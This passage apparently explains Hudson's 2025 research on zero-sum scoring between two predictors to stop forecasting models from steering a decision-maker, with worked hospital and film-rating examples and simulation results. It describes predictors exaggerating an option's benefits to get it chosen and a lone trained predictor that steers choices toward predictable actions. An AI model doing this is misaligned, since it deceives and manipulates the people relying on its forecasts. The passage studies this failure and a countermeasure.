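- The decision-maker follows the rule for disagreements. With two predictors, averaging their forecasts also works under a mild condition on the decision-maker's preferences.
- The actions are specific enough. A diner who asks only about restaurants leaves the predictors free to influence the choice of dish. Splitting the options in half repeatedly keeps this manageable, since about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

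The predictors gain nothing by lying about actions that the decision-maker doesn't take, but small lies about those actions aren't penalized. If the decision-maker chooses at random among several acceptable actions, the predictors have a reason to be honest about all of them. To make a lone predictor honest, the decision-maker would have to give every action some chance of being chosen, including disastrous ones.

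A proof that an equilibrium exists also doesn't guarantee that gradient training will reach it. If both copies forecast 95% under extra care, changing one forecast to 94% affects neither the hospital's decision nor the score. The own-seat slope for that forecast is zero, so training can leave the false forecast in place even though a large change would improve that copy's score. If the hospital gave extra care to 5% of these patients at random, each seat's slope would be 0.05 × 2 × (0.20 − 0.95) = −0.075, and the forecast would start to fall.

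Hudson's 2025 paper also proves that only scoring rules of this competitive form can work, apart from an optional extra payment that depends only on the other predictor's forecasts. Such a payment can break the constant sum. For instance, if each copy received a bonus equal to the other's forecast, both would earn more if both forecast higher. Ordinary self-play would not account for this shared interest, which enters only through the cross-seat terms.

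### When one predictor knows more

The requirement that both predictors know the truth is the hardest to meet. For example, a hospital is choosing between two drugs, and both predictors know drug A's effect exactly, but the second is wrong about drug B by 30 percentage points. If the first predictor reports honestly, it receives 0 when the hospital chooses A and an average of 0.09 when the hospital chooses B. The first predictor could exaggerate B's benefits by 10 points to get B chosen and still receive an average of 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. The second predictor loses from this but has no reason to object, because it doesn't know it is wrong.

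The rewards still sum to zero, but the incentive to steer returns because the forecasts differ, just as the steering term f′(m)(p1 − p2) returns when p1 ≠ p2.

One suggested remedy is to use two instances of the same model and make small random changes to each one's input. If the model uses 1,000 earlier ratings to predict how a user will rate a film, each instance might see the list with ten ratings changed. The instances would make slightly different forecasts, but neither would have a predictable advantage. The steering term would be positive as often as negative, and it would be small as long as the forecasts stayed close. But a small change in the input can sometimes cause a large jump in the forecast, and a model that anticipated such jumps might distort its forecasts.

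### Experiments with copies of one model

Hudson tested the zero-sum reward in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The simulated decision-maker chose at random but favoured actions with better forecasts, so every forecast had some chance of being tested. To maximise the incentive to steer the decision, the training differentiated each score through the forecast's effect on that decision.

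Hudson compared a lone predictor with two versions of the competition. In the exact version, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, the same model produced two different forecasts through dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Dropout resembles perturbing the inputs.

The lone predictor became the most accurate on the actions the decision-maker chose, because it steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With either version of the competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising.

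A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Training it against an exact copy had about the same effect as cutting the gradient through the decision. Hudson attributes this to nearly identical gradients, as the calculation for equal forecasts would predict. The dropout version removed more of the steering, and faster, though its advantage over the exact version was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small differences between the forecasts reward the more accurate copy for getting an action chosen, which helps to correct forecasts that would otherwise go untested.

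The results also held with the squared-error score, with averaged forecasts and with more than two copies. They support the calculation for copies of one model, including copies that disagree slightly. They don't cover a predictor with a lasting advantage over its opponent. Also, a simulated decision-maker with eight options is much easier to model than a person reading a forecast.
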